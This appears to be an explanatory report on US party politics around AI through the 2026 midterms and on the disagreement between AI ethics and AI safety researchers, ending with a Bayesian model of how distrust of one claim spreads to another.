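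Competition with China appeals to both parties. Newsweek scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster) on several topics. On national security, Democrats averaged 3.9 and Republicans 4.4, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026).

Democrats also reacted to who was using AI. In April 2025 a large group of congressional Democrats demanded that DOGE, the government cost-cutting office associated with Elon Musk, stop using it, though they supported lawful uses of AI in government. Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) cites this as an example of one party's actions setting the other's position, and argues that such dynamics matter more than ideology. The timing of the polls fits this argument, since Democrats became the more worried party only after Trump returned to office.

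The administration's line on extinction softened in 2026. American and Chinese leaders discussed AI safety in Beijing in May, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*. In late September the heads of AI companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence that Trump called "morally binding", according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary. Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which is nearly the same word that researchers who warn about extinction use for what they fear.

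### Two attempts to override state laws

Many states passed AI laws while Congress passed almost none, and much of the industry wanted Congress to override the state laws (known as preemption). In May 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, turned against the idea. Her state had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. That margin exaggerates the agreement, because a compromise had just collapsed and senators who liked the provision had little reason to keep supporting it when it was going to fail.

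Republican leaders tried again that autumn, with the annual defence bill, and failed. In December Trump signed an order that set up a team to challenge state laws in court and asked officials to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework to Congress. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes the rival plans that followed, including one from the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and one from Blackburn. No framework had passed by late September 2026, when News From The States reported that Congress could plausibly pass only a weak measure on electricity costs before the election (*‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development*, 2026). A Republican bill on those costs then failed.

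During these fights, more politicians took up the claim about jobs. In September 2025 Hawley declared that AI was working "against the working man, his liberty and his worth". A month later Bernie Sanders, the left-wing independent senator who sits with the Democrats, released a staff report estimating that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. Hawley and Blumenthal also proposed that the government test advanced models for the risk that people lose control of them. The claims about jobs and extinction therefore had prominent supporters in both parties at the end of 2025.

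### Data centres become a national issue

The claim about energy and water gained most of its political backers in 2026. In March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause data centre construction while lawmakers wrote rules for AI. The bill made limiting construction a remedy for every harm that AI might do, so people who worried only about jobs or extinction also had a reason to support it.

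In August Trump wrote that the only reason for communities not to want data centres was "if they want to end up being backwards and poor". Other Republicans were moving the other way. In September Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, paused approvals of new data centres (Hawking, 2026, *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition*). Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic candidate for governor, called the pause a scam that Abbott would end after the election. Abbott lost the election, and the state lifted the pause later that month.

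On 11 November, Hawley became the first Republican senator to support a national moratorium. A spokesperson said the pause should last until Congress guarantees that data centres won't raise household electricity rates, according to a report reproduced in VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley*. Less than a week later, leading House Democrats also called for a national moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Supporters of a moratorium were concerned about different harms. Hawley wanted to protect households from higher electricity bills, while Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez wanted rules for AI itself.

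### The factions

Members of each party disagree about AI almost as sharply as the two parties do. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 18*, divides each party into supporters and opponents of AI, giving four groups. The table further divides the sceptical Democrats by the harm they care about most. It summarises what prominent members have argued in public, though individual members' views differ.

| Faction and examples | Energy and water | Jobs | Unreliability | Extinction |
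|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology right: Vance, the investors Marc Andreessen and David Sacks | Build as much as possible | AI makes workers more productive | The main fault is left-wing bias in chatbots | Exaggerated, and an excuse for regulation |
| Populist Republicans: Hawley, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon | Data centres push up household bills | AI enriches an elite at workers' expense | The main danger is to children who trust chatbots | Taken seriously by both |
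| Labour-focused Democrats: Sanders and several unions | Pause construction until there are rules | The main complaint | Seldom prominent | Sanders takes it seriously, unions seldom raise it |
| Environment-focused Democrats: Representative Frank Pallone, the group Climate Power | The main complaint | Secondary | Seldom prominent | Seldom prominent |
| Safety-focused Democrats: Scott Wiener of California, Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan | Views vary | El-Sayed links AI to jobs and the cost of living | A reason to test models | The main complaint |
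| Democrats who favour AI: the investor Reid Hoffman, Representative Ritchie Torres, Governor Gavin Newsom of California | Data centres bring investment | Help workers adapt | Seldom prominent | Light rules are enough |

No faction has made AI's unreliability its main complaint, which may help explain why Democrats and Republicans have similarly low trust in AI's answers. Populists in both parties come closest to accepting all the claims about AI harms, so a voter who accepts them all could be comfortable with either Hawley or Sanders.

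Politicians who agree about harms may still disagree about remedies. Saunders compares Hawley with Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Biden. Both attack the power of technology companies, but Khan tried to block mergers, while Hawley has concentrated on companies' legal immunity for what users post and on banning TikTok.

Some politicians fit two rows. Saunders places Alex Bores, a New York legislator who proposed paying the public a dividend from AI, among the Democrats who favour the technology. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* calls him an AI safety champion. Both descriptions can be true, because a person can want the benefits of AI and also think it could be catastrophic. Newsom's record doesn't fit neatly with the view that safety is a Democratic cause, because he vetoed Wiener's 2024 bill on catastrophic risks before signing a lighter one in 2025.

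### Money in the 2026 midterms

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted for the whole House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and many state offices. It was the first general election in which super PACs created to influence AI policy spent heavily. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot give money to candidates. As of 6 November, Gage had counted $72.3 million of spending by AI-focused super PACs, with more reports due in December. The technology right spent $27.9 million of this, and groups wanting stricter rules spent $44.4 million.

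| Network | Main backers | Aim | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI | One light federal law in place of state laws | Lost its three main competitive races, but won safe seats and a Florida House race |
| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Binding rules for the leading developers | Its four leading Democrats won, but four of the five Republicans Gage names lost |
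| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI-industry employees, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Make the AI industry's money a liability for candidates | All the candidates they targeted lost |

The super PAC Leading the Future had raised over $100 million by June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), and finished the cycle with more than $20 million unspent. But AI-focused super PACs were minor participants in the campaign. Musk alone contributed more than $400 million, and Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertising against data centres.

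Most voters who saw the super PACs' advertisements would not have learned much about AI. On election day, Curi (2026) reported in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that the networks of Leading the Future and Public First had mostly avoided the subject on television and online. Their spending is therefore little evidence of whether voters reward a position on AI. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together did campaign openly on AI.

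### What the results prove about AI

In the 2026 midterms, Democrats won control of Congress and gained at least 262 seats in state legislatures. *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) reported that they also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia with hard-line positions on data centres. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) partly credits voter anger over data centres for these victories. That anger may have helped, but the results are weak evidence that it did.

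Public First backed candidates from both parties with the same aim. Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost, so a candidate's party predicted the result better than the network's support did. The two groups that attacked candidates saw all their targets lose, but party could explain that too. Their 11 targets were ten people, because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage cautions that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the national swing.

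Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next day had scores that counted them as AI boosters. But it did not give the share of boosters among all House Republicans, so its figure doesn't show whether boosters lost more often than other Republicans. If 85% of all House Republicans were boosters, for example, about 13 of any 15 losers would be boosters even if AI made no difference.

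Polls of voters' reasons gave very different answers:

- In NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.
- In NBC's October poll, 3% named data centres as the most important issue facing the country.
- Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, reported that AI was the bottom option, at 1%, when his firm asked what had driven people's votes, according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

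These results are compatible because a voter can name many major factors but only one most important issue. A Democrat who had decided months earlier to vote against Republicans could sincerely call data centres a major factor, even though they would have voted the same way without the issue. The 56% is therefore closer to a measure of how many people cared about data centres than of how many changed their vote because of them. Data centres could still have had an indirect effect despite the two small figures, since voters who worried about the cost of living may have blamed data centres for their electricity bills.

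The evidence on whether data centres helped Democrats as an issue is mixed. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reported that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who did not, citing figures from Dave Vorland, who works for a group backed by technology companies. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reported a poll for Climate Power in which voters in battleground areas preferred Democrats on data centres by 21 points. Vorland's group and Climate Power both have an interest in the answer. Even if the advertising figures are right, they may not show that the advertisements hurt candidates, since those in harder races may have been more willing to try the subject.

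### Ballot measures

The clearest votes on AI were local contests over data centres, and the side that wanted limits won 40 of 41 (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five complete bans and twelve partial ones, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement that also covered other kinds of development.

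These votes show strong opposition in the places that held them, but they are not representative of the country. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counted 21 of the 41 in Ohio, and four were separate rezoning questions in the town of Wilmington. Campaigners usually collect signatures where people are already angry, and a resident can vote against a nearby building without objecting to AI.

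Party seems to have mattered little in these contests. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw not much difference between the Democratic and Republican areas that voted for restrictions. In a Bowling Green State University poll shortly before the election, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres, a share that would be hard to reach without many Republicans.

### Officials and voters

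Members of Congress are more clearly divided over data centres than voters are. Newsweek's scores on the issue averaged 3.64 for Republicans and 1.97 for Democrats, on a scale from 1 to 5. The party averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. Among voters, majorities of both parties opposed a data centre in their own area by the summer.

Parties with similar average scores can still be deeply divided internally. If half of a party's members scored 1 on jobs and the other half scored 5, the party would average 3, the same as a party whose members all scored 3. Disagreement between Hawley and the technology right could produce a similar split among Republicans, so the average scores alone don't show whether the parties agree or are both split.

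The gap between Republican officials and Republican voters was widest over state laws. Toscano and Stone work for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that opposes preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal ones. The institute's three polls in 2025 found overwhelming opposition to preemption in both parties, and the overall margin was about three to one in June and November. In its survey of almost 6,200 people for the 2026 report, 62% of voters nationally thought states should be free to regulate AI in businesses and homes. These results call for some caution because the institute has taken a side and few respondents will have followed the arguments about preemption closely. But they are consistent with the Senate vote and with the other polls in which most Republicans wanted more regulation.

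When Toscano and Stone also showed voters statements by public figures without naming the speakers, 44% agreed with Hawley's attack on AI as an enemy of the working man, 35% with Sacks's call to cut red tape and build more than any other country, and 32% with Andreessen's description of AI as a moral obligation. Because hiding the names removed the elite cue, the results show which arguments appeal to voters on their own, not which would win a partisan fight. Republicans might have answered quite differently if they had known that Sacks's statement came from Trump's adviser on AI.

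The parties are harder to compare on extinction risk. *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) counts 42 senators and 120 House members in the next Congress who have made statements taking catastrophic risk from AI seriously. Amram used an AI model to grade the statements and checked nearly all the senators but fewer of the House members. The totals aren't broken down by party, so they don't show whether concern about extinction in Congress is bipartisan.

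### Absorbed or cross-cutting?

The economist Arnold Kling argues, in an exchange with Saunders, that Americans are fitting AI into their existing party divide. He thinks AI matters intensely to one group, college-educated Democrats, who add opposition to AI to the other causes of the activist left. In the spring of 2026, about 20% of Democrats viewed AI favourably and 56% unfavourably, while Republicans split evenly at 33% each. Saunders thinks Democrats are hostile to AI partly because its best-known owners are Trump's allies and partly because it threatens the value of a degree. But younger, better-educated Democrats, who have the most to fear from that threat, are slightly more favourable to AI than older ones.

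The other reading is that AI cuts across the parties. Hawley and Sanders oppose the industry, Hoffman and Andreessen support it, and neither pair shares a party. Saunders, who has argued for both readings, reconciles them by saying that donors, officials and campaign staff have split in a new way, while most voters are fitting AI into their existing loyalties.

The midterms support part of each reading. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area and still mostly voted Republican. This is evidence against a realignment in which AI matters more than party, but also against full absorption, since their opposition went against their own president.

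A third possibility is that opposition to data centres is becoming a position that candidates of both parties have to take, like opposition to crime. *Reason* suggests this explains why Democrats who advertised on the issue did poorly, since they could not easily distinguish themselves from Republicans who had also turned against data centres. Abbott and Hawley moved that way in 2026, as did Mike Rogers, the Republican who lost to El-Sayed in Michigan. Trump has not, and *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) points out that the president can veto any federal law. If Democrats in Congress pass a moratorium and Trump vetoes it, Republican voters will have to choose between their president and a policy many of them like.

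The readings also lead to different predictions about 2028. Kling expects Democrats to boo anyone who speaks up for AI at their convention. Andy Hall, a political scientist whom Saunders cites, expects a mass backlash only if unemployment rises by about two points and people clearly blame AI. Saunders is watching whether the pro-AI Democrats gain or lose ground, and would conclude that the split was only ever a quarrel among donors, and the original reading wrong, if voters still don't divide over AI within an election or two of a large rise in unemployment or a wider revolt over data centres.

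## Why do critics of AI disagree about which harms are real?

People who study AI's harms for a living split into camps before the American political parties did. AI ethics researchers mostly think AI is wasteful, error-prone and oversold, and many add that warnings about extinction help advertise AI as powerful. AI safety researchers mostly think AI is becoming very capable, so job losses and loss of control are serious dangers and its electricity use is a minor issue. Both camps want to restrain AI companies, and neither formed around a political party.

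### The two packages

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, is one of the best-known people who hold the first package of views. In a lecture reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she said that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking a model a question to consulting a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru's research institute, DAIR, criticizes companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most mental work. According to its paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*, these companies use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

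The second package appears in a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) quotes questions from the letter, including "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" and whether to build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

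Energy is the part of this second package least connected to the rest. Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* defends people who worry about extinction, and it doesn't dispute any figures on electricity or emissions. Brennan even argues that caring about the distant future is a reason to take climate change more seriously, but that people who expect AI to be the larger threat will put AI first. People can rank a harm low without thinking the claims about it are exaggerated, though the two are easy to confuse in an argument.

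Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, describe the safety and ethics camps as stereotypes that few people fit exactly. They trace much of the conflict to a disagreement about whether developers will be able to build AI agents that nobody can control. People in the safety camp think they eventually will, and people in the ethics camp think this is very unlikely or impossible in the foreseeable future. This leads to disputes about urgency, money and regulation, and to distrust. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible needs another explanation for why clever people keep talking about it, and the wish to sell AI is an obvious candidate.

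### Stochastic parrots

The founding text of the first package is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, which asked whether language models could be too big. It discussed environmental harm first, citing an estimate that developing one translation model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about what an average person emits in 57 years. Bender and her colleagues objected that poor communities would suffer most from climate change while benefiting least from models trained mainly on English. They then turned to bias in text taken from the internet and to people's habit of reading meaning into fluent writing. They defined a language model as a system that stitches together forms of words "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot".

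This paper links the claims to model size. A bigger model uses more energy, is trained on more text that nobody has checked, and sounds more convincing to people who then trust it too much. A reader persuaded that size is the problem therefore has reason to hold several of these beliefs at once, although someone who picks them up from friends may never have heard the argument.

People also lost their jobs over the paper. Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots* recounts that Google fired Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, after she refused to take her name off the paper. Many in AI ethics saw this as evidence that companies punish people who describe present harms.

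### The letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and gathered over 30,000 signatures. It cited the parrots paper in support, but Margaret Mitchell and her three co-authors on that paper attacked the letter. Mitchell told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and set priorities that suited the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. Reuters also noted that Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

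The Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement on extinction two months later. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. To critics, this looked like companies advertising the power of their own products. The journal *Nature* responded with an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*).

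### Is extinction talk hype?

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres gave the suspicion its most developed form. They coined "TESCREAL" for seven outlooks that they regard as one bundle:

- transhumanism, which favours technology that enhances human beings;
- extropianism and cosmism, which look forward to settling space and creating new kinds of minds;
- singularitarianism, the expectation that people will soon create superhuman intelligence;
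- rationalism, a community devoted to better reasoning;
- effective altruism, which tries to do the most good using evidence;
- longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future.

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarizes an argument by Gebru and Torres, who trace this bundle of ideologies to the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century and say that its wealthy supporters have put tens of billions of dollars into it. In their view, these ideas drive the race to build AGI, which produces systems with no defined purpose that nobody can properly test. They argue that framing the project as a matter of safety lets companies look like guardians of humanity while escaping blame for the harm they do now. Gebru and Torres also object to the race's energy use, because they say it takes resources that the people harmed by the race need.

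Brennan replies that Torres treats everyone who accepts one idea in the bundle as if they accepted them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI but have no interest in settling space. The label covers both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants AI research paused indefinitely, and Marc Andreessen, who thinks people will die if AI is delayed. Brennan grants that the people it covers share some assumptions, such as that the future will soon become very strange, but says the real disagreement with Torres "is about factual matters", meaning how likely AI is to cause extinction in the coming decades.

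In this part of the dispute, the belief that AI could end humanity seems to act as an identity marker. Listeners infer a person's whole worldview and social circle from it. Even if the history of the belief is accurate, it doesn't show whether the belief is true, because people can hold a correct view for bad reasons.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the narrower claim that extinction talk works as advertising and finds gaps between its steps. Investment in AI rose along with extinction talk, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. More investment would not necessarily distract anyone from present harms either, though according to the paper, executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could do so.

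The evidence about motives is also mixed. Altman signed the statement and leads a company that profits from looking powerful. Andreessen also profits from AI investment, yet he dismisses fear of extinction as an excuse for regulation, which is odd if that fear is good for sales. Extinction talk may both help a company's reputation with investors and expose it to laws it doesn't want.

### Separate careers

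The two camps of critics, AI ethics and AI safety, were trained in different fields. Bristow and colleagues describe AI ethics as growing out of research on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science. They trace AI safety to old problems in control theory and a community formed around preventing extinction. The ethics camp complains that the safety camp has more funding and is better at recruiting students and placing people in government. People in the safety camp dispute this.

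Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, measured how separately AI safety and AI ethics researchers work. They collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, classified each by its vocabulary, and mapped who had written with whom. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. If the camps were equal in size and people chose partners at random, about half would. Chains of five or fewer co-authorships connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels.

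The gap is real, but "schism", Roytburg and Miller's word for it, may be too strong. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51% had used both camps' vocabulary. Under the study's definitions, a purely safety author and a purely ethics author can't share a paper, so the 83.1% must depend on a looser way of assigning people to camps. People also tend to write with others who study the same subject, and the study doesn't compare this gap with the one between two neighbouring fields that get along.

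Roytburg and Miller also report that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two camps, and they conclude that contact between the camps depends on a few people. But the figure was 52.9% when the camp labels were shuffled, so most of that dependence comes from the network as a whole and has little to do with the disagreement.

### Does extinction talk distract from present harms?

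*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests the most common complaint against the safety camp, that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online studies in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines, with opening paragraphs, about AI as a catastrophic threat. A second group read about present harms such as bias, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

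The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. An asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and a dash marks a combination with no reported result.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
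| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

Reading about extinction made people take extinction more seriously, and there is little sign that they took present harms less seriously as a result. Only the fall of 0.42 in Study 2 favours the distraction claim, and it narrowly missed significance after correction. It didn't recur in the larger third study. That study's published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 is unlikely. Participants also rated present harms as likelier than existential ones throughout. These results fit the surveys in which people who worry about one AI harm tend to worry about the others.

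*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people in the safety camp write, welcomed the finding but objected to Hoes calling the other subject "sci-fi doom". Gilardi concluded in a University of Zurich press release that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

The experiments don't test the version of the complaint that matters most to the ethics camp, which is about competition for limited resources. Participants could rate every harm as serious, but a foundation with money for ten projects has to choose. Each grant for research on loss of control is one fewer for research on bias, even if every trustee worries equally about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention among the questions that Hoes and Gilardi leave open. Participants also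 saw the headlines only once and answered straight away, whereas legislators hear the arguments for years.

The evidence is mixed on whether talk of extinction draws institutions' attention away from other AI harms. Extinction risk reached the White House, Downing Street and a British government summit in 2023. But President Biden's order that year covered discrimination and workers as well as loss of control. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned policymakers against being distracted by them. Data centres still became the main AI issue of the 2026 midterms. None of this shows what officials would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Researchers could come closer to an answer by counting the hearings, grants and staff devoted to each harm before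 and after the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

### What each camp did with contrary evidence

AI's record in mathematics is the hardest thing to reconcile with the first package. AI systems earned gold-medal scores at the Olympiad in 2025, and in 2026 they solved research problems that had been open for decades. Bender and colleagues had written that language models succeed only at tasks that can be done by "manipulating linguistic form".

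A defender can answer that a formal proof is a string of symbols that follows rules, which is why a computer can check it. This makes the sentence defensible but much weaker, because a system that does research mathematics by manipulating form may do much other work the same way. "Just by chance" is harder to defend, because a device that gives random answers doesn't produce proofs that pass a checker.

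Some of the critics have since narrowed the "stochastic parrot" claim. Mitchell (2026), in *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*, says the phrase was meant to name the logical error of treating fluent language as proof of intelligence. *Hunting undead stochastic parrots* finds the original claim refuted on some readings and sound on others. It reports that Mitchell now separates language models from the larger AI systems built around them and doesn't count the systems as parrots.

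In *🎯🦜* (2026), the artist and critic Eryk Salvaggio rereads the 2021 definition line by line and defends a version in which the models produce fluent text without informed intention or accountability. Salvaggio thinks a chatbot that can look up a train's position is more useful but still only responds to text. Salvaggio finds it hardest to accept the definition's claim that the text reflects no model of the reader's state of mind, since companies train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers.

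On these readings, the argument is about what a model's words mean and who is accountable for them, and no mathematical result could refute it. This partly returns to the original argument, since the 2021 paper also made accountability the test of real communication. But most people who repeat the phrase mean that AI can't do much. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) contends that this usage now misinforms the public, because the term described models trained only to predict text, and today's models have had a great deal of further training.

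Mathematicians have had a similar argument. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration titled "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", which soon had over 7,000 signatures. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that standards of understanding have changed before, for instance when mathematicians accepted proofs done partly by computer. Both sides can accept that the models are capable and still disagree about what mathematics is for.

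Both camps can cite error rates to support their views. Safety researchers can point to how far errors have fallen on some tests, and ethics researchers to how often assistants still got the news wrong in 2025. The experience of Najib Idrissi, a mathematician in Paris, fits both descriptions. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes getting real help with proofs from models, but also asking two or three other models to find the mistakes in any promising argument and then reading it critically.

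The labour data are awkward for both camps. If AI is becoming able to do most work, its effect on total employment should eventually show, and the 2026 studies found no general loss of jobs. People in the safety camp can say that the losses will come later, which may be true but means that no present figure could count against them. If AI can't do the work, the ethics camp needs another explanation, such as managers who overestimate AI or an industry slowdown, for the trouble young Americans have had in occupations exposed to AI.

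### Changing one belief and keeping the rest

Salvaggio is the clearest example of a critic publicly revising a single belief. In Cybernetic Forests' *on flocks*, Salvaggio announced "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" for AI agents, preferring to describe them as flocks, but still writes as a critic of the industry. Karen Hao likewise accepted a correction to the water figure in *Empire of AI*, which did not affect the book's wider case against OpenAI.

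Torres, once a longtermist philosopher, gave up the ethics of longtermism but kept much of the fear of catastrophe that usually goes with it. Torres came to see the outlook as deeply harmful. Yet Brennan quotes Torres as writing that, if technology keeps advancing at this rate, a global catastrophe is almost certainly "a matter of when rather than if", and says that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research.

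Other people's views fit neither package. Idrissi uses AI heavily and is "extremely concerned" about its environmental, economic and political effects. In *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, Ng (2026) opposes any use of the models because of their environmental harm and the companies' conduct. Ng still asks mathematicians to plan for a world where the models are very good at mathematics, and to redefine their job as the study of how people understand mathematics.

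Opinions on extinction risk hardly moved, even in the eight-week collaboration between worried and sceptical forecasters. But campaigners have begun to change what they talk about. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) concluded that messages about extinction had not produced lasting public action, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. A campaigner can switch to those topics without lowering their estimate of extinction risk.

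### Working across the split

One way to connect AI's current harms with existential risk is to show that the first can contribute to the second. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the political and social damage from today's systems could make other existential risks worse, so people worried about extinction have reason to care about it now. This argument may persuade the safety camp more than the ethics camp, which could resent the suggestion that discrimination matters because of what it might lead to.

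Bristow and colleagues start from what the camps agree on. Both think that technology companies don't take responsibility seriously enough, and both support regulation, often the same proposals. Bristow and colleagues also value "surprising validators", people whose agreement carries weight because it isn't expected from their side. Anyone with an unusual mixture of views can be one, but fewer people have such a mixture when they adopt all of their side's beliefs together.

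Roytburg and Miller propose that AI safety and ethics researchers work together. They could test a model's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around its safeguards) and its equal treatment of different groups in the same benchmark, so that a developer couldn't improve one score by neglecting the other. Ethics researchers could use safety researchers' tools for examining a model's inner workings when they audit it for bias. Safety researchers could borrow methods for consulting the people a system affects to help decide which values it should follow. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI was founded to bring the two fields together, but Roytburg and Miller point out that its call for papers still puts them in separate tracks.

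## Does the package damage alignment researchers' credibility?

It could, but nobody seems to have measured whether it does. Experiments about a scientific journal and a chatbot show that people trust a source less once it seems to belong to the other political side. Experiments about climate scientists, however, show that they can take many public positions without losing credibility. Alignment researchers mostly warn about loss of control and extinction and tend to treat electricity use as a minor issue, but listeners who see everyone who worries about AI as one group may also blame them for other people's claims.

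### How doubt about one claim spreads to another

Few people can check an estimate of extinction risk, so most judge it by how much they trust the person giving it. That person's record on other subjects is evidence of how reliable they are. Bayes' rule, used earlier to explain how Ann and Ben could read the same report and disagree, can also be used to work out how much one apparent mistake should lower trust in a source.

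Suppose a listener thinks it 70% likely that a source is reliable, meaning right 95% of the time. If the source isn't reliable, it is right half the time, no better than a coin. The listener starts with a 20% belief that AI could end humanity, and then the source asserts it. The listener first works out the chance that the source is right about any given claim:

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815

The source would therefore assert a true claim with probability 0.815 and a false one with probability 0.185. Hearing the assertion raises the listener's belief to

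(0.2 × 0.815) / (0.2 × 0.815 + 0.8 × 0.185) ≈ 0.52

Now suppose that the listener had earlier become convinced that the same source was wrong about data centres' water use. Reliable sources make a mistake 5% of the time and unreliable ones 50%, so trust in the source falls from 70% to

(0.7 × 0.05) / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.19

The chance that the source is right about the next claim falls to

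0.19 × 0.95 + 0.81 × 0.5 ≈ 0.585

and its warning about extinction now raises the listener's belief only to

(0.2 × 0.585) / (0.2 × 0.585 + 0.8 × 0.415) ≈ 0.26

The listener has learned nothing new about extinction, yet ends up half as convinced.

If the source was right about water, the listener's trust in it should have risen to 82% after the claim, and belief in its second claim, about extinction, should have risen to 62%. The listener's mistake about water therefore produces a 36-point error about extinction. The mistake is also harder to correct, because the listener now discounts the source that could have corrected it.

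People who doubt a claim but aren't sure it is false also lose some trust in whoever makes it. The table shows the results for listeners who differ only in what they think of the water claim.

| View of the first claim | Trust in the source after hearing it | Belief in the second claim |
|---|---|---|
| Has not heard it | 70% | 52% |
| Convinced it is false | 19% | 26% |
| Thinks it 10% likely | 40% | 34% |
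| Thinks it 90% likely | 80% | 61% |
| Convinced it is true | 82% | 62% |

A party gap on one claim could therefore create a gap on another. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer 2026 survey, Democrats were 21 points more likely than Republicans to expect AI to harm the environment. If everyone who expects that harm believed a warning about it, and everyone else was convinced the warning was false, the parties would differ by about 8 points in their average belief in extinction risk (0.21 × 36). The real effect should be smaller, because many people who don't expect the harm are only unsure, and few people hear both warnings from the same person.

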